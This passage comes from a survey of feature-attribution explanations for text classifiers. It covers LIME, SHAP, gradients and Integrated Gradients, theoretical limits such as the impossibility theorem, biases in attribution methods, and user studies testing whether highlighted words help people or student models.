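Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal Z$ is the distribution of such changes (the neighbourhood), and $\ell$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ on the changed input. For all eight methods, the simple models $\mathcal G$ are linear, and their coefficients are the attribution scores. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in what $g$ has to match.

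| Method | Changes to the input | What the simple model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Removing combinations of features, with different weights | Outputs |
| Leave-one-out | Changing one feature at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Adding random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adding random noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Adding vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
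| Gradient times input | Scaling the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |

DeepLIFT doesn't fit this scheme, and neither do several methods developed for images.

The formula leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose an explanation imitates the model well in one neighbourhood. There is then always another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least

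$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,0,x)$$

This is the worst error that even the best simple model must make somewhere.

The model scores the review "not bad" at 0.8. Subtracting a word's leave-one-out score from 0.8 gives the model's score when that word is missing. The two scores total 1.1, so subtracting both predicts −0.3 for the empty review, but the model returns 0.5. Scores for words kept alone are exact for the empty review and for single words, but predict 0 for "not bad". No pair of word scores can predict all four versions of the review well, because the effect of "bad" reverses when "not" is present. Even the best compromise, with a freely chosen constant, is off by 0.2 on each version.

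The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Han and colleagues prove it by constructing a neighbourhood around an input where the explanation is wrong, but that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. The theorem also sets no useful minimum for the error when the model is linear, because one explanation can then be right everywhere.

They use that special case to recommend methods. If a model is simple enough for an explanation to reproduce it exactly, a good method should do so. For continuous inputs, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input instead return each coefficient multiplied by the input, though a small change to what they match would make them return the coefficients alone. For inputs that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP and leave-one-out. For inputs that can take many separate values, they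 find none of the eight methods suitable in general.

Text can fall into any of these categories, because a word's presence is binary, its identity is a choice from a vocabulary of thousands, and its embedding is continuous. A method that passes when words are removed is therefore not guaranteed to pass when they are replaced with other words.

Their experiments used tables of numbers. In one, they explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. A good method should rank features low only if changing them makes little difference. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The choice of test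 therefore strongly affects which method does best, even if the test looks neutral.

### Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets

Some methods don't score words at all, but look for a set of words that is enough to produce the output. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, compare these sets with Shapley values. A minimal sufficient subset $S$ of a text $x$ satisfies two conditions:

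$$f(S)=f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(S')\neq f(x)\ \text{ for every } S'\subsetneq S$$

The model gives the same or nearly the same output on the subset of words $S$ as on the full text, but not if any part of $S$ is removed. For "not bad", the only such subset is both words together, so "bad" is indispensable by this definition, although its Shapley value is zero.

Camburu and colleagues used models made of explicit rules, so that there was no doubt about how they worked. One returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. It gives 0.7 to "The movie was good, it was actually nice." The minimal sufficient subset is "nice", since that word alone produces the 0.7. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". "Good" gets credit because, without "nice", it would raise the score from 0 to 0.6.

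The model returns 0.9 for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." and the subset is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" therefore gets about three times as much credit as "very", even though only "very" is in the subset. Camburu and colleagues regard both explanations as ground truth. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation and the subset a pointwise one.

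Neither version is always enough. Another rule-based model adds up its scores for the appearance, smell and taste of a beer. In "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the scores for smell and taste cancel out. The minimal sufficient subset is therefore "amazing" and "appearance", which doesn't show that the model also scored the other two aspects. The Shapley values do include them, but "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats all aspects alike.

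Deleting words can also create effects that have nothing to do with the original prediction. A third model rates only the smell, and attaches each judgement to the nearest aspect in the text. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell.", it should use "peculiar" and "smell", and those two words are the minimal sufficient subset. But when "Tastes" is deleted, the model attaches "horrible" to "smell" instead. As a result, "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". These values correctly describe how the model behaves on texts with words deleted, but are misleading about the full text. Sufficient subsets can mislead in the same way. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", a model that rates only taste can use the second "amazing" if the first is deleted, so the second appears in a sufficient subset even though the model didn't use it in the full text.

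People's intuitions might help settle which explanation is better. Lundberg and Lee reported a study in which participants divided credit for the maximum of three numbers just as Shapley values would, but the paper doesn't say how many people took part or what instructions they received. Camburu and colleagues point out this gap. They would leave the choice to users, and suggest that the two explanations may be most informative together. In the first film review, the subset shows that "nice" was enough, and the Shapley values show that the model can also respond to "good".

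### What the impossibility theorem proves

People usually ask what would happen if the input changed. Shapley values don't give a dependable answer, even for two words. Suppose a second toy model ignores "bad" completely. It returns 0.5 for an empty input or "bad" alone, and 0.8 for "not" alone or "not bad". Its Shapley values for "not bad" are 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the same as for the first model. Deleting "bad" would halve the first model's score and leave the second's unchanged, but nobody could tell from the Shapley values which model they had.

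Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It applies to methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

The second property is linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the same score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

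The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the region that interests the user. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration inside that region with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks can generally do this.

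Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows near the input, for example whether its output rises or falls as the feature increases. The user may apply any rule at all, as long as it relies only on the attribution scores. The theorem then says

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the model in the class where that chance is lowest. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination of the two than flipping a coin, which gets 0.5 on both, or always giving the same answer, which gets 1 on one and 0 on the other.

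The reason is easiest to see in a model with one feature, where the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(1)-f(0)$. Two models can both output 0.5 at 0 and 0.8 at 1, even if one's output is rising at 1 and the other's is falling. Both attributions are then 0.3, so the attribution doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because if a model uses only one of them, that feature must get the same score as in the one-feature case.

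Two later summaries misstate the theorem. It concerns how little an attribution method's scores guarantee when the method meets certain requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that disagreement is unavoidable. The proof also needs a large range of models that the user can't rule out, but each model can be very simple, as in the one-feature example. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead describes the theorem as showing that linear models can't capture highly complex ones.

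The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this task because they also depend on what the model does far from the input, at the baseline.

Requiring a guarantee to hold even for the worst-case model is a demanding standard, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at more typical cases. For models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random and under certain conditions on the baseline, they show that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight datasets of tables and images, and found the true answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients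 were close to random guessing, both at identifying which way to change a feature and at detecting whether it mattered. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method was much better than chance on images. They propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times with altered inputs.

For text, the theorem applies most directly to embeddings, which vary continuously. The result is also expected to hold for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The pair of toy models shows that Shapley values can be uninformative in that case too. For a user who wants to know what happens without "bad", the advice to query the model means using leave-one-out.

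Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly how much an explanation at one point reveals about the whole model. They start with all the models that would give the observed output, and keep those that would also have the observed explanation. The explanation counts as informative only if the remaining set is less complex, which roughly means it is less able to fit random labels. By that standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't limit how the function bends elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

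This is consistent with the gradient's success in the earlier paper, which was limited to tiny changes around one input. Günther and colleagues also note that gradients become informative if the model is known to have small slopes and little curvature, and that SHAP does if the tree is known to be shallow. Alternatively, a developer could guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. The researchers doubt that, without such information, current explanations of individual decisions would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the right to an explanation. Their analysis concerns tabular data, though the argument about slopes isn't specific to tables.

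### Favoured positions and punctuation marks

Methods can also disagree because one of them miscalculates the quantity it is meant to compute. If Kernel SHAP tested too few versions of a long review and returned 0.1 for a word whose Shapley value was 0, that would be an error. It is harder to say whether a method's systematic tendencies are errors.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences in texts with random labels, so there was nothing to explain. In one dataset, each text was a random sequence of 20 periods and commas. In another, each was a random ordering of distinct punctuation marks, and a third mixed "table", "the" and periods. The researchers trained the language models BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 texts from each dataset, using ten random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

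Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest in 1,000 test texts. Because there was no signal to find, every position and every kind of token should rank highest about equally often. They measured how far the results departed from this even spread with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows some of the results.

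| Method | Position bias, periods and commas: BERT | ModernBERT | Token bias, distinct marks: BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first position in the texts made of periods and commas. Integrated Gradients treated the positions more evenly but favoured periods over commas. ModernBERT, the newer model, had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons but more token bias in 15 of 18.

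The researchers attribute at least part of the bias to the methods, because different methods showed different biases on the same model. But even a model that has learned nothing useful could be more sensitive to its first token, and a plain gradient that favoured that token would then be accurate. It seems clearer that there was little to rank, since removing the top token, or keeping only that token, hardly changed the models' confidence, whichever method had picked it. A method always has a highest-scoring token, even if all its scores are negligible, and a reader who sees only the highlight can't tell whether they are.

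For a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT to recognise descriptions of cause and effect. These models did work, both reaching F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the researchers presented them in all six orders. If the same sentence dominated in every order, each position would have contained the top token a third of the time. On BERT, the methods leaned slightly towards the last sentence, particularly in non-causal texts. A shared lean like this may well come from the model. On ModernBERT's causal texts, however, a version of SHAP had a bias of 0.11 and LIME only 0.01, and the model alone can't account for that gap.

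In the experiments with random labels, the method that differed most from the others also had the most position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the most token bias in four of them. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an outlying explanation is more likely to be unreliable. But part of this pattern comes from how bias and disagreement are measured. If five methods are close to an even spread and one isn't, it will be furthest from both the even spread and the other five.

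### Training models so that explanations agree

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) tried to make the methods agree more closely on a BiLSTM with attention and DistilBERT, two models like those in the dispute over attention. Some of the improvement came from measuring agreement with linear correlation instead of rank correlation, which gave consistently higher agreement in the paper's experiments. Rank correlation can change a lot when small scores change slightly. For example, one method might give four words scores of 0.90, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and another might give the same words 0.90, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The rank correlation is only 0.2, but the linear correlation is above 0.99.

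The paper then applied two existing training techniques, Tying and Conicity, originally designed to make attention more faithful. The hypothesis was that methods disagree when the model's internal vectors for different words become entangled. Both techniques raised agreement significantly for all models and datasets, with little loss in the models' accuracy. This supports the idea that entanglement contributes to the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the explanations became more accurate.

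The methods agreed least on texts that were easy for the models to learn. This may be because an easy text contains more evidence than the model needs. In that case, as in the capped sum, leave-one-out gives each word almost no credit, while Integrated Gradients divides the credit among the words.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* instead rewarded agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients while training small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also improved between methods not used in the training, rising from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On another dataset, about electricity, the added reward lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

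Why this works isn't entirely clear. The plain gradient matches the average gradient along a path if the model is linear along that path, and the trained networks did become closer to linear. But weight decay made networks about as linear and barely improved agreement, so linearity alone can't explain the result.

In the toy model, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and keeping the word alone give the same credit only if each word has the same effect whatever the other word is. If "not" always lowered the score by 0.1 and "bad" always lowered it by 0.4, "not bad" would score 0. The three methods would then agree, but the model could no longer handle negation. A model with thousands of features allows more compromise between agreement and capability, but any agreement gained this way comes from changing the model rather than from explaining the original one better. Even models that make the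 same predictions can have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the method fixed and compared models that agreed on the prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5.

More agreement could still go along with more faithfulness, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* includes one relevant test. The researchers added random features with no predictive value and checked how often at least one ranked among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened for 11.8% of inputs with ordinary training and 9.1% with training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. So the added agreement didn't come from crediting useless features, and SmoothGrad largely stopped making that mistake on the bank marketing data. However,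 the test catches only that kind of mistake, and two methods could pass it and still make the same mistake about how the useful features work together.

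## Whether highlighted words help people or other models

Training a model so that its explanations agree doesn't make them useful. Researchers have to test usefulness by giving an explanation to someone with a task to do, and the result can depend on the task.

### What the highlights are supposed to be for

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the word or saying why interpretability was needed. The reasons they did give varied and sometimes conflicted. Some wanted people to trust the model. Others wanted clues about cause and effect, models that would cope with changed conditions, extra information for a human decision-maker, or a way to check that decisions were fair. Even trust had several meanings. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, measuring its accuracy is enough, without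 any explanation. But trust can also mean knowing which cases the model gets wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

For saliency explanations, the literature offers at least five purposes, and each needs a different test.

| Purpose | Typical user | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's behaviour | Anyone who works with the model | Do people guess its output on new texts more accurately after seeing explanations for other texts? |
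| Finding errors | Developer | Do developers find more faults, or find them sooner? |
| Deciding when to rely on the model | Doctor, judge or moderator | Are decisions better than when the user sees only the model's answer and confidence? |
| Teaching | A person or another model | Does the learner do better later, without the explanations? |
| Justifying a decision | The person it affects | Does the explanation give the real basis for the decision, and can that person contest it? |

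An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because they had received more aggressive treatment. An explanation that marks asthma as lowering the risk would help a developer find this flaw, but a doctor assessing a patient might take it to mean that asthma is protective.

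Justification is the hardest purpose to test with a user study. Lipton argues that people can contest a decision only if its explanation makes claims that could be proved false. Measuring users' accuracy doesn't establish whether an explanation does this, and measuring their satisfaction helps even less, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge showed. Yet *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a means to justify their clinical decisions.

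Chaszczewicz argues against methods that claim to explain a model without reference to any task. She finds the same history in explanation methods for images, text and graphs. Researchers introduce a method with simple demonstrations, closer tests raise doubts about it, and later evaluations contradict each other. She suspects that a main cause is that methods aren't tied to tasks. For example, a proof that a method recovers the coefficients of a linear model may be irrelevant to someone using a complex one. Surveys don't help users much in choosing a method either, because they usually group methods by technique, such as gradients or attention, rather than by what a user could do with them.

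Her remedy is to develop a method for one real task and evaluate it on that task. Given the cases she describes, supporters of a general-purpose method would have to show that it works for each purpose they claim, although the cases don't prove that such a method is impossible.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output on a new text. Several early studies tested this by asking participants to guess the model's label for a text, but showed them an explanation of that same text. LIME's explanations can include an estimate of the model's confidence, so participants could read the answer from the explanation. Early studies also did not compare participants with people who saw the same examples without explanations.

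In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed two tests without these faults. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the first test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then guessed its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and guessed again on the same new inputs, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In the second test, participants saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then guessed what the model would predict after some of the words or values changed. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.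 In both tests, the researchers balanced the examples so that participants couldn't succeed by working out the correct label themselves.

Before seeing explanations, participants guessed correctly 62.7% of the time on text and 70.7% on tables. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on tables (p = 0.014) but by only 0.99 points on text (p = 0.834). The other four methods, which included rules, similar examples and a combination of all the methods, had no clear effect on text either.

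The study was too small to show that LIME works for tables and not for text. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on text runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the true effect could be harmful, zero or almost as large as the benefit measured on tables. The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance. The positive result needs caution too, because the researchers tested ten combinations of method and data. If none of them had any effect, at least one would still reach p = 0.014 about one time in eight (assuming the tests were independent). Hase and Bansal also advise caution because of the wide intervals.

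One of their examples suggests when highlights can help. The model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and participants had to predict its output after "sucks" was changed to "bothers" and some other edits were made. LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which remained in the edited review. With LIME or the similar-example method, participants answered correctly five times out of six, up from three out of six.

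In another case, the model's prediction switched from positive to negative when "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". LIME had given tiny weights to all the words it selected, including the three that changed, so its explanation gave no sign that changing them would matter. Only seven of the 13 participants who had seen explanations from the various methods answered correctly.

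Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". Higher ratings didn't reliably accompany more accurate predictions. On text, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People's ratings of an explanation may therefore be a poor measure of whether it helps them.

### Changing the model's mind

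Participants in Hase and Bansal's study said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explained examples. Guessing labels may also be too demanding a test, since someone can learn that a word matters without knowing how it combines with the others. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore let participants experiment with the model and, after they guessed the label, gave them three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

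The texts were genuine and fake hotel reviews. People can tell these apart only about 60% of the time, while the BERT model in the study was right on 89.8%, so participants had few ideas of their own about what the model should rely on. Their edits couldn't change the reviewer's experience of the hotel, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but not add a complaint about the staff. The 173 crowdworkers were split into seven groups of about 25. After every two training reviews, they had one test review without explanations, which reduced the problem of memory.

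The table shows the results for BERT. The last two groups saw explanations from a linear model trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 additional reviews. One of these groups also had a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each label.

| Shown during training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence during training (points) | Fall in confidence at test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
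| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Highlights from the linear imitation | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| The same highlights and the word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated Gradients helped them edit while the highlights were visible, but the benefit almost disappeared during the test. Such help would still be useful to a developer who can keep the highlights on screen while probing a model, but it doesn't show that the developer learns anything about how the model treats other texts.

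The word list had the clearest benefit, an estimated 14.3 points at test compared with no explanation (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). With the list, participants reversed the model's prediction on 31.6% of test reviews, against 12.4% without explanations. But the list describes the model's general associations, not the reasons for a single prediction. The group that saw only the highlights from the linear imitation had an estimated benefit of 5.0 points, with an interval that included zero. People may find it much easier to apply a list of general associations than to work them out from individual texts.

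Participants paid attention to the highlights, so LIME's failure in this study can't be explained by people ignoring it. The first word they replaced in a LIME example was among the 20% most highlighted words 67% of the time, a higher share than for any other method. But these edits were less effective than edits to words marked by Integrated Gradients or the linear imitation.

Even faithful explanations of a simple model gave people little that they could use later. Some participants worked with a linear classifier whose highlights were faithful because they came directly from its coefficients. These participants guessed its output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% without explanations. Their edits at test lowered the classifier's confidence by an estimated 2.9 points more than edits by participants without explanations. Arora and colleagues describe this difference as significant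 at the 0.05 level in their text but only at the 0.1 level in their table.

### Deciding when to rely on a model

Many people see an explanation only when they have to accept or reject a model's answer. Earlier studies of this situation often reported that explanations improved decisions. In one, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with a model's predictions and highlights. But the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better on average by leaving the decision to it.

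Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in every earlier study they compared. They tested whether explanations could make a person and a model more accurate together than either was alone, so they chose tasks where the two had similar accuracy. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers in total. In the main highlighting experiment, participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative with help from RoBERTa, a language model that was right on 84% of them. The highlights came from LIME. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy above 90% and 95%, which they couldn't reach by copying the model.

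People working alone got 82% right. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they got 89% right, better than either they or the model did alone. Adding highlights for the predicted label gave 88%, which was not significantly different from 89% (p = 0.24). Highlights also brought no significant improvement on book reviews. On questions from a law school admission test, where highlighted words would not have conveyed the logic, people saw written arguments instead, and these brought no significant improvement either.

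This null result is stronger evidence than the one for LIME in Hase and Bansal's study, because each group had about 100 people and accuracy varied little from person to person. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −2.5 to +0.6 points for the effect of highlights on beer reviews. This practically rules out a benefit of more than a point for these reviews and this kind of participant. Highlights could still help experts, people reading harder texts, or people who don't already know the model's confidence.

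The small overall effect also combined larger effects in opposite directions. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations for the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made the model's answer more persuasive without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did 5% better when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's errors on those reviews were obvious enough for participants to learn to discount its advice.

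They tried to reduce this excess trust by highlighting evidence for both labels, either always or only when the model was unsure (the adaptive version). They also replaced LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by a person. None of these changes significantly improved overall accuracy, though some made people less inclined to accept answers the model was unsure of. Still, on beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive version with human-chosen phrases found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

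Results with experts are mixed. Chaszczewicz describes two studies of credit card fraud detection that recruited the same group of experts. Jesus and colleagues reported better results with explanations than without them, but Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the experiment slightly and found no significant difference. In a third study, five anaesthesiologists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery more accurately when they had a model's predictions and explanations. The researchers didn't test the predictions without the explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

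Chaszczewicz also mentions a clearer success, in which explanations reduced people's over-reliance on a model. The task was to find a reachable exit from a maze, and the explanation showed or described the model's suggested path. She doubts that such a simple, artificial case will generalise. A person can also check the maze answer by following the path to see whether it hits a wall, while the highlights on "like" and "great" offer no similar way to check the label.

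### Misreading the colours

An explanation can also fail because people misread it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with the words coloured by their supposed importance. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

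The colours were assigned at random, so a word's colour was unrelated to anything else about it. Long words were as likely to be dark as short ones, and "terrible" was as likely to be dark as "the". If people judged importance from colour alone, word length and meaning should have made no difference.

People gave lower ratings to short words, and higher ratings in short sentences and where the sentiment was intense. Capital letters, grammatical role and when a sentence appeared in the experiment also affected the ratings. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which could explain why people overestimate its importance. The effect of sentiment suggests that people also rely on their own idea of what a sensible model would use. In the film review about acting, a reader might underestimate the importance of "is" even if it had the same shade as "acting".

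With so many ratings, even a small distortion can be statistically significant, so these results don't mean that every highlighted text will mislead its readers. But Schuff and colleagues found significant distortions with Integrated Gradients as well as random colours, and also in a German fact-checking task. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length, capitalisation and grammatical role on Wikipedia texts, with both random scores and SHAP values.

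Some of these misreadings are easy to fix. When the researchers replaced coloured words with bar charts, word length no longer influenced people's ratings. They could also reduce some distortions by estimating how people would misjudge each word and adjusting its colour to compensate. Neither change makes the scores more faithful, but both help people read them correctly, and even faithful scores are of little use if people misread them.

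### Teaching another model

Human studies are expensive, and a person can learn from only a few dozen examples in a session. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) replaced the people with other models. Its test treats an explanation as a message from the model being explained (the teacher) to another model that has to imitate it (the student).

1. The teacher labels a set of texts, and an attribution method marks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in each text.
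2. One student learns from the texts and the teacher's labels.
3. An otherwise identical student learns from the same texts and labels, but also receives the marks.
4. Both students label new texts without any marks.
5. The researchers compare how often each student gives the same label as the teacher.

If $A$ is the share of new texts on which student and teacher agree, the value of the explanations is

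$$A(f_{S,\hat E},f_T)-A(f_{S,\hat D},f_T)$$

Here $f_T$ is the teacher, $f_{S,\hat E}$ is the student that learned with explanations, and $f_{S,\hat D}$ is the student that learned without them. The correct labels are not used, so a good student also copies the teacher's mistakes.

Withholding the marks in step 4 is meant to keep a method from scoring well by encoding the labels in them. Suppose a method always marks the first words of a positive review and the next few words of a negative one. A student given these marks at test time could use them to predict every label without learning anything about reviews. The code doesn't help a student tested without the marks. Limiting the explanations to marked words also matters, because a method could otherwise give the student a complete copy of the teacher.

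The student can use the marks in two ways. One is to add a penalty during training when the student's attention weights differ from the marks. The other is to train the student to also predict which words are marked. To check that students could benefit from good explanations, Pruthi and colleagues first used labels and highlights from people. With 600 film reviews and the attention penalty, the highlights raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews, the gain was smaller, from 81.1% to 84.0%. The students did worse as the researchers randomly removed more highlights.

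They then compared attribution methods for a BERT teacher trained on IMDb reviews. The table shows agreement with the teacher for two of the students. The BERT student had 1,000 training texts and used the attention penalty. The BiLSTM student had 4,000 training texts and, since it had no attention mechanism, used the extra task instead.

| Marks seen in training | BERT student | BiLSTM student |
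|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Code for the label | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Attention did well with both students, and it and Integrated Gradients were among the most effective methods across the experiments. This is notable because researchers have disputed whether attention explains anything. The BiLSTM result also counters the objection that the words highlighted by attention suit a student whose own attention is being trained.

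The protection against encoding was less complete than Pruthi and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the label code doesn't beat having no explanation, which is true in nearly all their comparisons. But for the BiLSTM student in the table, the code raised agreement by 6.3 points, slightly more than LIME did, and even random marks raised it by 4.7. The extra task may have helped this student whatever the marks contained, which would make random marks a fairer baseline than no explanation. Compared with random marks, attention added 2.3 points.

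The rankings of methods were fairly consistent across different students and ways of learning. Their average Kendall's tau was 0.52, so about three quarters of the pairs of methods were in the same order. They agreed less with rankings based on deleting words, with a tau of 0.39. LIME came first in the deletion-based rankings but was one of the least effective methods for teaching students.

Pruthi and colleagues also ran the test with people. Thirty crowdworkers each read 40 film reviews with explanations, then guessed the model's output on 20 more without them. The model had misclassified half of the reviews, so people couldn't guess its output just by judging the sentiment. They guessed correctly 68% of the time after LIME explanations, 69% after attention and 75% after random highlights.

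With about ten people per group, none of the differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that random highlights are better. The p-value of 0.35 for LIME against random highlights implies an interval from roughly 22 points worse to 8 points better. The study also can't show that people learn nothing from these explanations, but it gives no support for assuming that what helps a model also helps a person. The BERT student learned from at least 1,000 texts, while the crowdworkers saw 40 with explanations and brought their own ideas about what makes a review positive.

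### Scores that stand in for human judgement

Researchers often skip user studies and instead calculate a score that they assume reflects an explanation's quality. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, tested this assumption on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on Wikipedia articles. A system must answer each question and select the sentences that support its answer. Sentences are larger units than highlighted words, but the usual scores compare them with people's selections, as plausibility scores do for highlights.

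The researchers took ten real systems and added five artificial ones, such as a system with correct answers and random supporting sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers rated 25 answers, all from one system. They judged, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and understand how the system had reached it. The automatic scores included joint F1, which combines the quality of the answer with that of the selected sentences and determines a system's place on the public leaderboard.

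Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Answer scores followed people's judgements of whether the answers were correct, but no explanation score matched a particular human rating in the same way. A statistical analysis of which measures vary together grouped joint F1 with the other sentence-selection scores, not with people's ratings of the explanations. The correlation between joint F1 and human ratings also seemed to weaken over time, falling from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative across systems submitted in successive 12-month periods.

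Schuff and colleagues interpret the decline as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. That is plausible, since developers were competing on joint F1. But the user study included only ten real systems, with five raters each, so each 12-month period covers very few systems. The weak overall correlations are better supported, because earlier studies of written explanations found the same. In one, the best of 11 automatic scores had a correlation of 0.39 with human ratings, while two human ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

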